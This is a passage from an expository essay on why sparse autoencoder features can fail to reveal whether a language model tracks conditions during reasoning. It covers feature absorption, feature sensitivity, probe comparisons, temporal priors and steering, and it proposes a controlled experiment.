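With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and 100 other directions, the cue keeps three quarters of its size, while by this measure at most 1.4% of the rest remains.

This result depends on the assumption that different passages of reasoning share no direction apart from the cue. If conditional reasoning had a stable direction, an autoencoder could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The analysis therefore shows how a word could displace reasoning in the features, without showing that this happens.

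### When a narrower feature takes over

A feature with a reasonable label can be inactive on text that fits the label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letters of words. In Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead.

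The direction of this narrower "short" feature contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but the narrower feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues ablated it, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they ablated any other feature. When they removed its "starts with S" component first, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the "short" feature.

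Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It happens because training penalizes total feature activity to keep few features active. Every time "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so the autoencoder could use one feature for each fact, or store both directions in the "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, two separate features need a total activity of 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing along their sum needs only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single feature incurs a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

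Something similar could happen with the side gate. In this hypothetical example, an autoencoder has a general feature for one event depending on another, and a narrower one for somebody needing a way in. Because the general feature applies whenever the narrower one does, the autoencoder could store the general direction in the narrower feature. The general feature would then be active on "if she has an essay to finish, she will study late" but not on the sentence about the gate. A researcher who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the condition. Switching the general feature on might not help, because it would add information the model already had.

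### How often a feature misses similar text

Researchers label a feature using texts on which it is active, and those texts don't show how often the feature is inactive on similar ones. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* for an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen texts on which a feature was active and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

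Most features scored well, but of 1,347 features whose activity closely matched their labels, 82 were active on at most half of the similar texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People who didn't know where the texts came from judged that 79% of the texts on which the feature was inactive were indistinguishable from its usual texts, compared with 83% of those on which it was active. Poor imitations therefore don't explain most of the misses.

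These figures may be too favourable for features that matter in stories. Tian and colleagues cut the original texts to about 20 tokens and left out features that often became inactive as a result. They also left out features that were rarely active, so only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled remained. A feature that needs several sentences of context would probably have been removed. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders, so adding more features may make each one less reliable.

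Sensitivity determines how much we can learn from an inactive feature. Let $s$ be the chance that the feature is active when the model uses the condition, and $f$ the chance that it is active when the model doesn't. Finding the feature inactive multiplies the odds that the model used the condition by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Suppose the probability that the model used the condition starts at 50% and $f$ is 5%. An inactive feature lowers that probability to about 10% if $s$ is 90%, but only to 39% if $s$ is 40%. Nobody knows $f$ or $s$ for the conditional-reasoning feature. Tian and colleagues' method would give only a rough estimate of $s$, because it measures activity on similar text and can't show whether the model used the information in that text.

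### Information that the features leave out

An autoencoder can also lack a suitable feature altogether. For example, when Galichin and colleagues adapted one using only ordinary text, it lacked their reflection features.

A probe on the full activation can find information that no single feature represents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with features at detecting whether a user intends harm. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, with an AUC of at least 99.9%, and the best single feature did worse. Combining several features worked well on familiar prompts but less well on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected features to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

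They also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. Compared with probes on the original activations, these scored about 0.2 percentage points lower on familiar prompts and 4.8 points lower on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts to 3.9 points. All the features combined therefore captured most of the useful information, but not all of it.

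The same loss could be larger or smaller for conditional reasoning. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, so even a good autoencoder might not have a single feature for it. The same could be true of "this condition matters to the conclusion". In CICM, the probes that recovered the current value when the model answered with an old one used the full vector, and a search through individual features might have missed the current value.

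### Why long texts are harder

A standard autoencoder processes the activation at each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that its training objective amounts to assuming that the codes at different positions are independent:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the code at token $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. An autoencoder can still pick up context, because attention has already copied earlier information into each activation. But the objective does not reward a feature for staying active throughout a passage where the same condition applies.

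The objective also assumes that about the same number of features is enough at every position. In the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, activations became more complex further into a text. If an autoencoder allows only a fixed number of active features, a feature for a condition stated several pages earlier could be left inactive because other features use up the limit, even if the model still has the information.

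One study tested autoencoders on sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb and the sentence means that old people crew the boat. When words were grouped by how similar their codes were, the standard codes suggested the misleading reading. A new method, which splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new, gave the right grouping. On stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event, while standard codes tended to group repeated words, such as every "and".

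Understanding these sentences resembles a small case of revision, but the experiment doesn't show that the features failed to represent a correction the model had made. The model processes "man" before "the boat", so its vector at "man" can't reflect the later words. Lubana and colleagues also compared whole codes rather than individual features, so a single feature could still have represented the correct reading.

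A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general questions. They then gave the model conversations in which it appeared to claim consciousness or spiritual powers. The probe's scores reversed on questions about those topics, so it scored false answers as true. Its scores on general questions stayed roughly the same.

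The model's own accuracy on questions related to the conversation about spiritual powers fell from 78% to zero, so the reversal was not just a fault in the probe. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a role. They argue that sparse autoencoder features could change in meaning in the same way, but they didn't test any. The effect was much weaker after science-fiction stories presented as fiction, so it is a bigger concern for the conversation experiments than for mysteries like the one about Rusty and Ezra.

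Some properties of reasoning may belong to a whole step instead of a single word. In Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, the researchers trained an autoencoder to produce one code for each step of a mathematical solution, given the steps before it. They compared it with standard features, either from the last token of the step or combined over all its tokens. These are the better results for each method:

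| | Always guessing the commonest answer | Token features | Step features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? (GSM8K) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
| Is the step correct? (MATH-500) | 70.7% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Is the step logical? (MATH-500) | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% |

The step features were also far better than token features at predicting a step's length and first word, which is unsurprising because they were trained to reconstruct the whole step. They predicted correctness better on one set of problems and no better on the other, so token features don't always miss properties of a step. Yang and colleagues retrained a copy of a language model to produce the step codes, so their features show what a network can learn from a step. This may differ from what the original model represents when it writes one.

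### Switching features off and on

A feature's activity alone is ambiguous, so a researcher might suppress the feature and see whether reasoning fails. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with the three features that were most active while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved mathematics problems. One was often active around phrases such as "let's see" and "isn't working", so they describe it as a monitor of reasoning.

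Suppressing any of the three also damaged the format of the answers. The models wrote much less mathematical notation, and at most 10% of answers still put the final result in the required box. The text became longer and more repetitive. Suppressing one feature made phrases such as "wait" and "let me think" more common, while suppressing the supposed monitor made them less common.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and formatting depend on each other. A simpler possibility is that removing any very active feature disrupts the model in general. Their main experiments can't rule this out because they don't include random features with similar activity. The same doubt would apply if suppressing a conditional-reasoning feature made the model keep the wrong conclusion about Ben.

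Amplifying a feature can also make a model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues strongly amplified each of three candidate reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. The first two drops are large, although the abstract describes the effects of steering as minimal. This test also had no random features for comparison. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering in the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a repair that works in a short story might fail in a longer one.

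### Features as a source of hypotheses

Sparse autoencoders can still suggest what to test, because they can reveal unexpected differences. Smith and colleagues found that a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the probes' success, even though the probes outperformed it. They note that simpler methods might also have found the problem.

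Ma and colleagues also defend this use. Their results don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that involves many features together. They recommend treating a difference in activity as a hypothesis and trying to disprove it with reworded text and interventions.

To study why a model fails to revise its answers, a researcher could list the features that differ most between stories where the model withdraws a conclusion and stories where it doesn't. The list might include a feature for conditions, but it might also include features for doubt, the answer format, or a detail that happens to be more common in one group, so each feature would need its own test.

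### A test of the conditional-detector claim

If a model keeps a conclusion it should withdraw because a conditional-reasoning detector is suppressed or absent, an experiment should show that the detector is less active in those cases, that this difference persists when the prompt is reworded, and that restoring the detector corrects the answer.

**Matched successes and failures.** The researcher writes many stories like Ana's, which the model can answer with "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and finds pairs that differ slightly in wording, where the model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two stories in a pair should differ before or within the sentence about the side gate. If they differed only after it, the detector would be equally active at that sentence in both, so its activity couldn't explain why the model answered only one correctly. Measuring the detector just before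 the answer would avoid this problem, but by then it might reflect an answer the model had already chosen.

Each condition appears in several paraphrases, including some without "if", such as "Ben needs the side gate to be open". Other stories contain "if" without a relevant condition, as in "Ana wondered if the cat was hungry". A feature that detects conditional reasoning should respond to all the paraphrases but not to these other stories. The researcher should choose the feature using one set of stories and measure its sensitivity on another.

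The researcher can try to repair the failures by setting the feature at the gate sentence to its level in the matching success, then counting how many answers change from "yes" to "can't tell". The same change should leave "yes" in place when the added sentence doesn't affect the conclusion, for example "Ben also comes round if the plants need water". If those answers change too, the feature may just make the model more doubtful. The researcher should also vary the wording of "can't tell", in case the feature promotes that phrase. Switching the feature off in the successes should produce the wrong conclusion.

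The researcher repeats these changes with random features from the same layer that have similar activity, changing the activation by the same amount. The test needs many stories, because reliably distinguishing a repair rate of 20% from a rate of 10% with random features takes about 200 failures in each group.

**A probe.** The researcher trains a probe to tell conditions that matter from conditions that don't, and tests it on subjects and wordings that it hasn't seen. Applying it to both the full activations and the autoencoder's reconstructions would help to explain failures in which the feature is inactive:

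| Probe on full activations | Probe on reconstructions | Restoring the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the condition | Finds it | Doesn't help | Other features represent the condition, and the error comes later |
| Finds the condition | Misses it | Doesn't help | The autoencoder leaves the information out |
| Finds the condition | Finds it | Corrects answers | The condition is present but has too little influence |
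| Misses the condition | Misses it | Corrects answers | The missing feature contributes to the error |
| Misses the condition | Misses it | Doesn't help | The model may have missed the condition, but this feature alone can't supply it |

The fourth result would support the claim most directly, if the random features had no similar effect. To show that the detector was suppressed, the researcher would also have to find what made it inactive. Patching earlier components from a successful run into a failed one could identify the cause, if one of them reactivated the detector and corrected the answer. Showing that the model had never learned a detector would be harder, because the autoencoder might have missed it. The researcher would need to train other autoencoders on text containing many conditions and check that neither they nor the probe could find one.
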